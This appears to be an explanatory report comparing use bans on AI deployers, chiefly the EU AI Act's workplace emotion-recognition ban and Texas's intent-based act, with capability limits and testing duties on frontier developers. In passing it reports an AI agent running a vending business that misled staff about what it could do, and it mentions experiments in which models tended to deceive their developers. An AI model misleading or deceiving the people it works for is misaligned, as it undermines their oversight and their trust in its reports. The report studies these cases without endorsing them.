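# Banning AI uses or limiting AI capabilities: duties on deployers and duties on developers

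## Who builds, sells and uses an AI system, and where the law can place a duty

Governments can try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) by regulating either end of the supply chain. They can ban particular uses of AI, such as monitoring employees' moods. Or they can require the companies that train the most capable models to look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before anyone misuses them. The European Union's AI Act does both, and lawmakers in US states have tried each.

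Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call the choice between regulating models and regulating uses a key debate in frontier AI policy, which concerns the most advanced systems of the day. They say supporters of regulating uses want developers to stay free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models want developers to carry the compliance burden so that everyone else can use the technology as they see fit. Both sides promise light regulation, but for different groups, and judging either promise requires knowing who does what between the training of a model and any resulting harm.

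### From the laboratory to the employer

Several organisations can be involved in a single tool for managing staff. A laboratory trains a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into many products. A cloud firm hosts the model on its machines, and customers send it requests over the internet. A software firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new examples, usually with far less computing than the original training. It builds the result into a product that writes shift rotas and summarises meetings. A reseller puts its own brand on the product. Finally, an employer buys it, connects it to the cameras in its meeting rooms, and uses it to report which workers look angry or bored.

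Real supply chains are less orderly. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted the relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents and found that a network describes them better than a line. Their search began from 36 large model suppliers, so the map is most detailed around those suppliers and probably less complete for resellers and employers. One firm often fills several roles, so the five firms in the staff-tool example could be two firms or one. OpenAI, for example, runs a research laboratory, supplies models and operates a chatbot. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, make the same observation about Google and recommend that lawmakers regulate each role regardless of which company fills it.

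Developers know a model best, but their knowledge has gaps. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper that Microsoft helped to fund, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) say that developers understand a model's limitations and known failure modes, but do not know how customers will use it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, also says that developers can judge what a system can do better than downstream users, who may have less expertise and less access to information about the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer of a single-task system often builds it with the customer and knows its purpose from the start, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its final uses. Belfield observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*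 (2025) that people often learn of a system's capabilities only after training, or even after release.

The laboratory controls the model's training and testing, the decision to release it, and the safeguards that keep it from producing harmful output, such as refusal training, filters and account checks. What the laboratory can change after release depends on how it delivers the model. While the model runs on hosted machines, the laboratory can update it, tighten a filter or close an account. If the laboratory publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, anyone can download, run and alter them. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal and a supporter of open weights, concedes in *Responsibility follows control* that the developer can then no longer withdraw every copy, monitor use or ensure its safeguards stay in place.

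Cloud firms charge by usage, so they already measure each customer's computing operations, chip hours and energy use. They can also cut a customer off immediately, which Curl and Rozenshtein count among the main attractions of regulating them. But usage data reveals little about what the computing is for. An hour of chip time spent on staff rotas looks much like an hour spent analysing faces. To tell them apart, a cloud firm would need to look more closely at what its customers are doing, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed tracking could expose trade secrets.

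The software firm knows what its product does and which trade it serves. Such firms are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, according to Reed and colleagues, yet they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. According to Buytaert, they decide which data and tools the system can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what goes into the log. In the staff tool, this firm decides whether the product accepts video and whether it has a button for reporting moods. It can remove that button quickly if it runs the tool as an online service, but if customers have installed the tool on their own machines, it can only offer an update, which they may not install.

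The reseller in the example changes the name and the brochure but not the software. It knows its customers and what it promised them. It chooses whom to sell to and on what terms, and it can later end a subscription or pass on a warning, but it cannot repair the model. Its brochure may still have legal weight, because under the AI Act as the EU amended it in July 2026, a system's "intended purpose" depends partly on the provider's promotional and sales materials (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

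Only the employer knows that the system is analysing the faces of particular workers, and why. The employer can stop using the system at any time without anyone's help, but it cannot correct the model and may never find out if the tool mistakes tiredness for hostility. Reed and colleagues likewise say that professional users understand their own use best but may not know about faults that someone further up the supply chain has already found. The workers, whom Reed and colleagues would call recipients, feel the effects but had no part in producing them.

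Firms in the chain can be unaware of a risk because another firm keeps what it knows confidential or does not realise that it has created the risk, or because the risk arises only when components from different firms interact. Reed and colleagues infer that a law which puts the whole burden on one party makes that party answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. The inference is persuasive for defects, such as a model that misreads certain faces. It is much less persuasive for the decision to read workers' emotions, because the employer knew the purpose and could have chosen otherwise.

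### Use bans and capability limits

A use ban forbids using an AI system for a stated purpose, whatever model is inside it. A capability limit requires a developer to test for, reduce or withhold a dangerous ability of a model, whoever might use it. In their pure forms, the use ban binds the deployer, the party that uses a system under its own authority, and the capability limit binds the developer, the party that trains the model.

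The employer's duty and the laboratory's duty apply independently. Suppose the employer replaces the staff tool with a small program that its own technicians wrote, and uses it to read workers' faces. The employer still breaks the ban, though no general-purpose model is involved. If the employer instead keeps the tool and uses it only for rotas, nobody breaks the ban, but the laboratory must still find out whether its model can, for example, write working attacks on computer networks.

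The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, which is "identifying or inferring emotions" from biometric data. It defines a general-purpose model by its ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker puts it on the market. So the laboratory's model does not become an emotion recognition system merely because it could infer emotions from a face; someone has to build or use a system for that purpose.

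That unused ability is a latent capability, meaning something a model can do even if nobody has intended, advertised or discovered it. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of off-the-shelf general-purpose models on pictures of faces. Four of them named the emotion correctly more than 60% of the time. Most recognised happiness in over 80% of cases, and almost none recognised contempt. This is a poor basis for judging an employee, but a software firm could build a feature on it without training the model further. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored below 25%, which the paper treats as an anomaly. Such a low score is ambiguous, because a model can fail the test either by being unable to judge faces or by declining to.

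An ability that nobody uses doesn't violate a use ban, but it is the main concern of a capability limit, and the stakes can be high. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the US developer Anthropic gave to a selected group of firms in April 2026, finds and exploits software flaws far better than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that its skill at writing attacks is about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that it did not train the model for this and that the skill emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that explicit training on such tasks is the more likely cause.

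A capability limit applies whether or not the developer intended the model to have the capability, because the duty depends on what the model can do. The duty is harder to meet when the developer did not train for the capability, because it must then search for abilities it has no particular reason to expect, rather than test for a skill it already knows about.

### Whom a rule binds, what triggers it and what it demands

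Labels such as "use-based" and "model-based" obscure three separate choices a legislature has to make: whom to bind, what measurable fact brings that party under the rule (the trigger), and what the party must then do. One choice does not determine the others. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, is a standard example of use-based regulation, yet it would have bound developers as well as users. It would also have required paperwork, whereas a ban requires parties to refrain from a use. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, concerned catastrophic harm, but its trigger was based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is an imperfect proxy for dangerous ability. Legislators use it because, as Belfield explains, the ability itself may be discovered too late.

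| Rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | Demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use ban (pure form) | Deployer | Use of a system for the named purpose | Abstain |
| Capability limit (pure form) | Developer | A dangerous ability, or a stand-in for one | Test for the ability, reduce it or withhold it |
| Texas HB 1709 | Developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses | AI decisions that materially affect access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar goods | Risk management plans and impact assessments |
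| California SB 1047 | Developers | More than 10^26 operations in training and, after an amendment, at least $100 million in compute costs | A safety plan, and reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | Large frontier developers | The firm's spending, for instance more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Left open, from disclosure to close supervision |

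The last row shows a third option, which places duties on large firms themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour it because some dangers do not come from any one model, such as the theft of a research secret or an employee sabotaging a firm's safety systems. They also describe hybrids, in which a single large model brings the whole company under supervision. Their proposal covers frontier development and leaves narrow systems, such as those for facial recognition, to other law, so it would not apply to the employer with the cameras.

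Rules on AI use also differ in when they apply. Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), notes that "regulating uses" may mean prosecuting people who misuse AI or imposing duties that every user must meet in advance. He worries that prosecution alone may not cope with the scale of misuse. If AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police have 10,000 cases, and the developer whose model made them possible may face no consequences.

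### How the EU came to have both layers

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices outright, set conditions for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Over the next three years, as products like ChatGPT spread, the Council and the European Parliament negotiated duties for the makers of such models and added them to the text. The Act that the EU adopted in June 2024 therefore has rules for uses and separate rules for general-purpose models, and the July 2026 amendments kept this structure. Article 1 lists prohibitions of certain AI practices and, as a separate item, rules for placing general-purpose models on the market.

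The Act's term "provider" causes confusion because it covers both layers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accordingly distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. In the staff-tool example, the laboratory and the software firm are both providers, with different duties, and the employer is the deployer. Academics add to the confusion by using "deployer" differently. Reed and colleagues, who find the Act's labels unhelpful, call the firm that adapts the model the "deployer", while Curl and Rozenshtein use "application deployers" for companies that build products. Under the Act, a firm that alters a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk becomes the provider of that system, and the original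 provider has to cooperate with it.

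## How a use ban binds the deployer

Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices that the EU forbids outright, prohibits using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban applies to the employer with the cameras. It has five parts: an actor, an act, a purpose, a setting and an exception.

The wording of Article 5 is short, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which appeared two days after the ban began to apply in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what Article 5 means, but national regulators are likely to start from them.

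### The ban on reading emotions at work, part by part

The employer is the deployer here, because it decides to run the tool and controls how it runs. The managers who open the mood report are not deployers, because they act under the employer's procedures. The employer remains the deployer even if it hires a contractor to operate the cameras on its behalf.

The ban prohibits deployers from using the system, and the Commission reads "use" broadly. It covers running the system at any point in its life, building it into other software, and misusing it in ways the supplier could not have foreseen. An employer who uses the software to read emotions breaks the ban even if the supplier's contract forbids that use.

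The banned purpose is inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. This includes faces, voices, posture, gait, heartbeat and typing rhythm, but not written text. So the employer breaks the ban if the staff tool detects anger in a worker's voice, but not if it reaches the same conclusion from the words of the meeting transcript. Calling the result an "attitude" rather than an emotion makes no difference. The ban does not cover detecting physical states such as pain and fatigue, or simply observing an expression, so a program may count smiles but may not infer from them that a person is happy.

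"Purpose" here means what the system is for. The employer's motive is mostly irrelevant, so a well-meaning employer can still break the ban. For example, the European Commission considers a system prohibited if it tracks the emotional tone of video calls to prevent conflict within a team, or if it measures job satisfaction or motivation.

The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work applies in any place, physical or virtual, where people do work assigned to them, including shops, cars and video calls. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. The EU singled out work and education because of the imbalance of power there, and it also doubted that such systems are reliable across cultures and individuals. The ban does not cover customers, so a call centre may track callers' anger but not its staff's. Emotion recognition outside work and education counts as high-risk,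 which brings duties instead of a prohibition. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an autistic employee, but not to look for burnout or depression across the workforce. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. Measuring boredom is normally forbidden, but the Commission accepts it where a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, such as around hazardous chemicals, provided the employer does not reuse the data to judge performance.

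The Commission also permits a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's own training if personnel managers never see the results and the system does not affect the working relationship. Article 5 does not mention this exception, so an employer who relies on it takes a legal risk, because a court could hold that the Act allows exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. The guidelines as a whole create similar uncertainty. The Commission says the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the highest fines, yet it reads both "emotion" and "workplace" broadly.

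### Changing the model and changing the use

None of the five parts refers to a particular model, its size or its training. Variations on the staff tool show what does matter.

| Change to the staff tool | Does the employer still break this ban? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different laboratory's model replaces the first | Yes | The use is the same |
| The employer's own technicians write a small AI program to do the job | Yes | The use is the same, and the employer is now also the provider |
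| The tool judges mood only from written transcripts | No | Text is not biometric data |
| The tool watches customers and leaves staff out | No | The ban covers work and education, though other duties may apply |
| The tool warns drivers who are falling asleep | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| The tool looks for early signs of burnout | Yes | General well-being is not a medical reason |
| The tool detects boredom in workers handling dangerous chemicals | Probably not | The safety exception applies if the use is strictly necessary |

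An employer in breach can make the use lawful by changing what the tool analyses, whom it watches or why, but not by replacing the model. The only technical conditions are that the input is biometric and that the tool counts as an AI system, which under the Act means that it infers from its input how to generate outputs. A manager who watches the same faces and draws his own conclusions therefore does not break Article 5.

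Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains in its main guidance on the bans, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, that the rules concern specific situations in which someone puts an otherwise lawful system to a forbidden use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that Article 5 prohibits practices, not technologies. Legislators therefore do not have to revise the ban each time a laboratory releases a stronger model.

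### Most of Article 5 also binds sellers

A pure use ban would punish only the deployer, but most of Article 5 of the EU AI Act also bans placing a system on the market and putting it into service. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside a physical product. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use one's own system.

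If the software firm sells the staff tool with a button for reporting workers' moods, it breaks the ban when it first offers the product in the EU, even if no employer ever uses the button. If it instead sells the feature for studying shoppers, and one customer points the cameras at its cashiers, the customer is clearly in breach, while the firm's position depends on what it could foresee and what it did about it. The law can therefore keep a product built for a banned purpose off the market, but it needs the duty on deployers to deal with products that also have lawful uses.

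The Act does not specify which sellers it covers. Lawyers Evans and Nance, of the firm Norton Rose Fulbright, point out that Article 5, in its original wording, lists banned acts without using the words "provider" or "deployer". They conclude that it reaches anyone who makes a banned system available, whatever brand is on it. The Commission's guidelines discuss only providers and deployers and leave the question open. The 2026 amendments mention the deployer only in the provisions on sexual deepfakes, so they do not settle the question for the emotion ban.

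The ban on live biometric identification by the police is the closest Article 5 comes to a pure use ban. It covers systems that recognise people at a distance in public places, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watch list, and it prohibits only their use. A company may sell such a system to a police force without breaking this ban. The police may use it only where strictly necessary for one of three aims: finding missing people or victims of certain crimes, preventing a serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or locating suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

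Even then, the country's own law has to allow the use, and the police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours, but if authorisation is refused, they have to stop at once and delete the results. It makes sense to bind only the user here, because the same cameras and software can be used for lawful and unlawful searches. Whether a search is lawful depends on the occasion, which the police control and the manufacturer does not.

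### What the guidelines expect of general-purpose suppliers

A supplier of a general-purpose assistant is in a more difficult position than a firm that sells a tool built only to detect emotions, because the assistant can also do many other things. The European Commission still expects suppliers to keep off the market any system, including a general-purpose one, that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or to be used directly for a prohibited practice. It also expects them to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee, and to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts.

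The Commission expects less of a supplier where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, and it gives emotion inference as its example. The supplier may be unable to tell whether a customer is using the feature on staff or on shoppers, or whether a medical or safety reason applies. It can then rely mainly on its terms of use and clear instructions. If it learns from a report or its own platform checks that a particular customer is breaking the ban, it has to act. It may monitor for misuse where appropriate, but it should not watch everything its customers do.

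Two details leave the laboratory's position uncertain. First, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the guidelines address general-purpose systems but not the models inside them. They cover a laboratory that offers a finished assistant, but give less guidance to one that supplies only a model for other firms to build on. Second, the Commission suggests in a footnote that the ban may apply to a seller placing a system on the market if the technology is merely *capable* of inferring emotions. Taken literally, this would turn a use ban into something close to a capability limit, since ordinary general-purpose models already have some of that ability. The footnote also fits poorly with the main text, which allows suppliers of general-purpose systems to rely on terms and instructions. The main text is more plausible because the Act defines emotion recognition systems by their purpose.

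### Texas requires proof of intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (House Bill 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is a narrower kind of use ban. It superseded the much broader House Bill 1709. The act's general prohibitions bind both developers and deployers, but only those who intend the harm. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. The act also prohibits violating constitutional rights, but only if that was the party's sole intent.

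Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act. In a case against a developer, the attorney general must prove that the developer built the system with the forbidden aim. Showing that the system could cause the harm, or that a customer used it to do so, is not enough, because the Act shields a defendant when another person misuses its system. A laboratory that sells a general-purpose model for ordinary business is therefore at little risk under these provisions. In a case against a deployer, the attorney general must prove that the deployer used the system with the forbidden intent. Statistics showing that its decisions harmed one group more than others do not prove this by themselves.

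If the employer with the cameras were in Texas, reading workers' moods would not in itself violate this Act. If the employer used the mood reports as a pretext for dismissing older workers, the attorney general would have a case, but only with evidence of the plan. If the tool misread older faces as hostile and the employer dismissed those workers because it believed the reports, the Act would not apply, and the workers would have to rely on other discrimination law. In the EU, the employer would be in breach in both cases as soon as it began reading moods.

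The intent standard protects general-purpose developers and employers who make honest mistakes. It also makes violations harder for the attorney general to prove, because the best evidence of intent is usually in the defendant's own files. The Act partly compensates by letting the attorney general demand a description of a system's purpose, intended use and known limitations. But the attorney general must give notice and allow 60 days to fix the problem before suing. The penalty is at most $12,000 for each violation that the party could have fixed, $200,000 for each that it could not, and $40,000 a day for one that continues.

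### Where use bans fall short

An EU regulator has to establish what the employer used the system for, though it does not have to prove a bad motive. That can be difficult with general-purpose tools. An employer might have a meeting-room camera and an AI assistant subscription just to take minutes, but a manager can also ask the assistant how the team seemed to feel and then delete the answer. The Act lets anyone complain to a regulator, but workers can complain only about monitoring they know of or suspect. The Commission's allowance for training makes proof harder still, because whether the use is lawful depends on who later sees the results.

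Employers sometimes do not know that they are using a banned function. In *EU AI Act Shock*, an article in the trade magazine UC Today, Scott (2026) describes "agent wellbeing" dashboards that put emoji faces beside call-centre workers' names, based on emotion readings from their voices. He warns buyers that vendors were still selling such products in April 2026, more than a year after the ban began. The article is polemical and does not show how common the products are, but it does show how an employer could buy a banned function under a harmless name or receive one in a software update.

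Article 5 contains no explicit requirement that the employer know the system infers emotions. An employer that regularly reads the dashboard can hardly argue that it was not using the system for that purpose, even if the vendor described the feature differently. It is less clear whether an employer that never opened the dashboard is in breach, and a court may have to decide. Ignorance can reduce the fine, since regulators must consider under the Act whether a breach was intentional or negligent. In Texas, an employer that did not know what its system was doing would usually not be liable, because it would lack the required intent.

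Private use is another gap, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for a "personal non-professional activity". A man who runs emotion-reading software on his wife's video calls is not a deployer, although data protection or other law may apply. The company that sold him the software still has its own duties. The European Commission interprets the exclusion narrowly. It counts freelancers and doctors as professionals when they use a system for their work, and it never treats criminal activity as purely personal, even if the person gains nothing from it.

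The gap matters little for emotion recognition, because the ban on it covers only work and education. It matters more for harms that people commonly inflict in private life. The Act covers criminals under the Commission's reading, but regulators who inspect products and fine companies are poorly equipped to find an anonymous fraudster.

An AI system can cause harm even when its deployer has no forbidden purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them and misled staff about what it could do. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These losses were trivial, and the people who deployed Claude wanted only to sell snacks. But if an agent damaged a computer network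 while doing an equally innocent task, a ban on hostile uses would not apply to its deployer, because the deployer had no hostile purpose.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists banned practices, partly covers cases where the deployer has done nothing wrong. Its ban on harmful manipulation applies to systems that have the *effect* of distorting people's behaviour as well as those with that objective. The Commission gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that itself adopts manipulative techniques, and it expects the provider to take precautions before release. In such cases, even a ban on uses relies on the developer.

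### Fines and enforcement so far

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. Small and medium-sized businesses face the lower of the two figures, so an employer with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €1.4 million. Each member state decides whether and how much its own public bodies can be fined, which matters for the ban on live identification because the offender would normally be a police force. EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million.

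The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. Early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them. That changed in September, when Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The inspections included the telemarketing industry, an obvious place to look for software that analyses employees' voices. No fine for breaking one of the original bans appears to have become public by early December 2026. The EU's 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes took effect only on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

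The case that brought the EU's AI rules to wider attention was about developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) describes incidents at AI laboratories as the rules' first test. No one has been fined under Article 5, which could mean that employers have complied or that regulators have not caught those who haven't. Scott's account of products still on sale is some evidence for the second explanation, as is the short time regulators have had to inspect anyone.

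## How a capability limit binds the developer

The developer of the staff tool can break a capability limit before any employer buys it. In its full form, the duty has four steps. First, a trigger, such as the amount of training compute, brings a model or its developer under the rule. Second, the model is tested for a dangerous ability. Third, the developer or a regulator compares the results with a threshold. Fourth, if the model exceeds the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, delay the release or withhold the model.

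Most law enacted so far requires developers to go through these steps and report on them, but does not limit what a model may be able to do. Several US bills from late 2026 would let the government block a model, but Congress has not passed any of them.

### Compute as a trigger

California's SB 1047 is the standard example of a rule that uses training compute to determine which models it covers. Its final text required developers to have a safety plan and take reasonable care, and barred them from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable damage. The governor vetoed the bill, and the law California passed a year later kept the compute threshold but omitted the bar on release.

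Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and that most supporters of the bill defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. A fixed number also covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, so legislators added the $100 million cost condition.

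A model can also become dangerous without much training compute. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better when it uses more compute on each question, but a trigger based on training compute doesn't count that use. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They add that dozens of small models working in parallel could be as dangerous as one large model, though none would cross the threshold alone.

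Then someone has to count the operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would need to answer:

- Does the total include the computing that produced artificial training data?
- If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, do the lost operations count?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the rule cover a new model that uses the design but needs far less compute?

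States could disagree about which models are covered, so the same model could be covered in California but not in New York. Developers could design their training to stay just under the line. Regulators would then have to audit training records, which would burden both sides and improve safety little.

Legislators have answered some of these questions. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts compute used for pre-training, generating artificial data and fine-tuning. California counts compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Neither answer deals with an efficient new design, which is the hardest case on the list because the developer would honestly report a low number.

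The main reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan is that a trigger only has to identify which developers must test their models, not measure how dangerous those models are. The tests can then separate harmful models from harmless ones. Compute works well as a trigger because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Setting the threshold too low makes some developers test harmless models, but setting it too high is worse because no one has to test the models below it.

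The AI Act partly addresses this by using its compute threshold to create a presumption. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could affect the whole EU market. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. It could therefore designate a model like o1-mini, but only after someone had noticed what the model could do.

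### Ability as a trigger

Instead of using a proxy, a legislature could write a rule for any model that can, say, break into a well-defended network. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would reward developers for not investigating their models, since a laboratory that found the ability would come under the law, while one that never checked could go on as before. They consider this especially harmful because the public learns most of what it knows about the risks of large developers' models from the developers themselves.

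They also doubt that legislators could define dangerous abilities well enough. Some worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive the developer, have appeared in experiments whose relevance to ordinary use is disputed. Dangerous properties may also emerge in the middle of training, when they are hardest to measure. A law that applies only after everyone agrees that a model is dangerous can't help anyone assess the danger beforehand.

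The incentive to avoid testing largely disappears if the law uses one fact, such as compute or spending, to decide which laboratories it covers and another to decide what they must do. If the law requires covered laboratories to test their models, failing to test is itself a breach. The AI Act works this way, requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

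A developer can still run a weak test by giving the model too little time, withholding the software tools that a real attacker would use, or stopping at the first refusal. The incentive to avoid testing then becomes an incentive to test weakly, which a regulator will struggle to spot from a written report. This is the best argument for outside testers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning supports it, although their warning is about triggers.

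### The firm as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan model their alternative, the $1 billion spending trigger, on financial regulation. A manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a medicine riskier after it leaves the factory, so the law can examine medicines one at a time. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies resemble banks in this respect because they constantly change their models, safeguards and surrounding systems.

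A trigger based on a company's spending would probably need less frequent revision, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators who know little about machine learning can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. Start-ups would stay outside the rule, and the government's few technical experts could concentrate on a handful of companies.

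Lawmakers have partly taken up the idea. California's current law combines the compute line with a revenue test, so its main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, used the same revenue figure, according to a CQ Roll Call story that ArcaMax carried. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, came closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea by tying coverage to AI research spending, according to one sponsor in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Spending is the better measure because a well-funded laboratory with no products may have almost no revenue and still train a very capable model.

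The o1-mini example also counts against a spending trigger. If a small, cheap model can be dangerous, a company that spends far less than $1 billion could train one. Ball and Ramakrishnan might answer that the biggest spenders usually reach a new ability first, so supervising them gives everyone else some warning. That is plausible for a company that starts from scratch, but less so for one that modifies somebody else's model or downloads published weights, because it gets the ability without paying to create it.

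A company-based trigger determines which developers a regulator supervises, but the regulator still needs tests to make the hardest decision, which is whether a particular model should be released. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements will concern the properties of models, but they object to making the whole law depend on those properties.

### Testing for an ability that nobody may have noticed

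Whatever triggers the limit, testers can find a latent capability only by trying the model out. The result depends on which tools they provide, how long they let the model work, and whether they remove its safeguards first. If the model succeeds, it has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong method.

Cybersecurity tests can be fairly direct, because a tester can build a realistic network and see whether the model breaks in. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested two OpenAI models this way and described the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not planted any way in. Both models took it over without human help in every completed run,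 and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. So the result does not prove that a customer could use either model to break into a defended company. It does show an ability that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lacked, since it never succeeded on the same range. The first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

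These results suggest that a legislature should not write a particular test into a statute. In less than eight months, the institute's easier network went from unbeaten to out of date, and its hardest network now cannot show which of the two newest models is better. A regulator would have to keep building harder tests as models improve.

Biology is harder to test because causing harm usually requires skilled work by hand. A model may answer written questions like an expert and still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic code.

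Access to the models made no significant difference. About 5% of the novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. This is only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because almost everyone failed, so the trial had little chance of detecting a modest benefit on the full set of tasks. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

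The trial measured whether a model helps people do something dangerous, which is what a capability limit is ultimately meant to control, while the cyber test measured only the model. But human trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 on models from the middle of 2025, and developers had released stronger ones by then. Waiting for such a trial before every release would delay models by months, but a regulator who relied on quick written tests instead might restrict models that give novices no real help.

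### Setting the threshold and choosing the response

Test results do not determine how much ability is too much. A threshold can be defined by a task the model can do, such as taking over a hardened network, by how much the model helps people, as in the biology trial, or by the expected harm. A task is the easiest to check, but expected harm is closest to what legislators care about.

Anthropic chose expected harm as the threshold in a draft federal bill that it circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. California's law uses similar figures to define catastrophic risk, but only to determine what a developer has to assess and report. Meeting them as a condition for blocking a release would be much harder, because the government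 would have to argue from a result such as the institute's to a prediction about deaths or losses. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary orders by requiring evidence, but that evidence often won't exist before the release.

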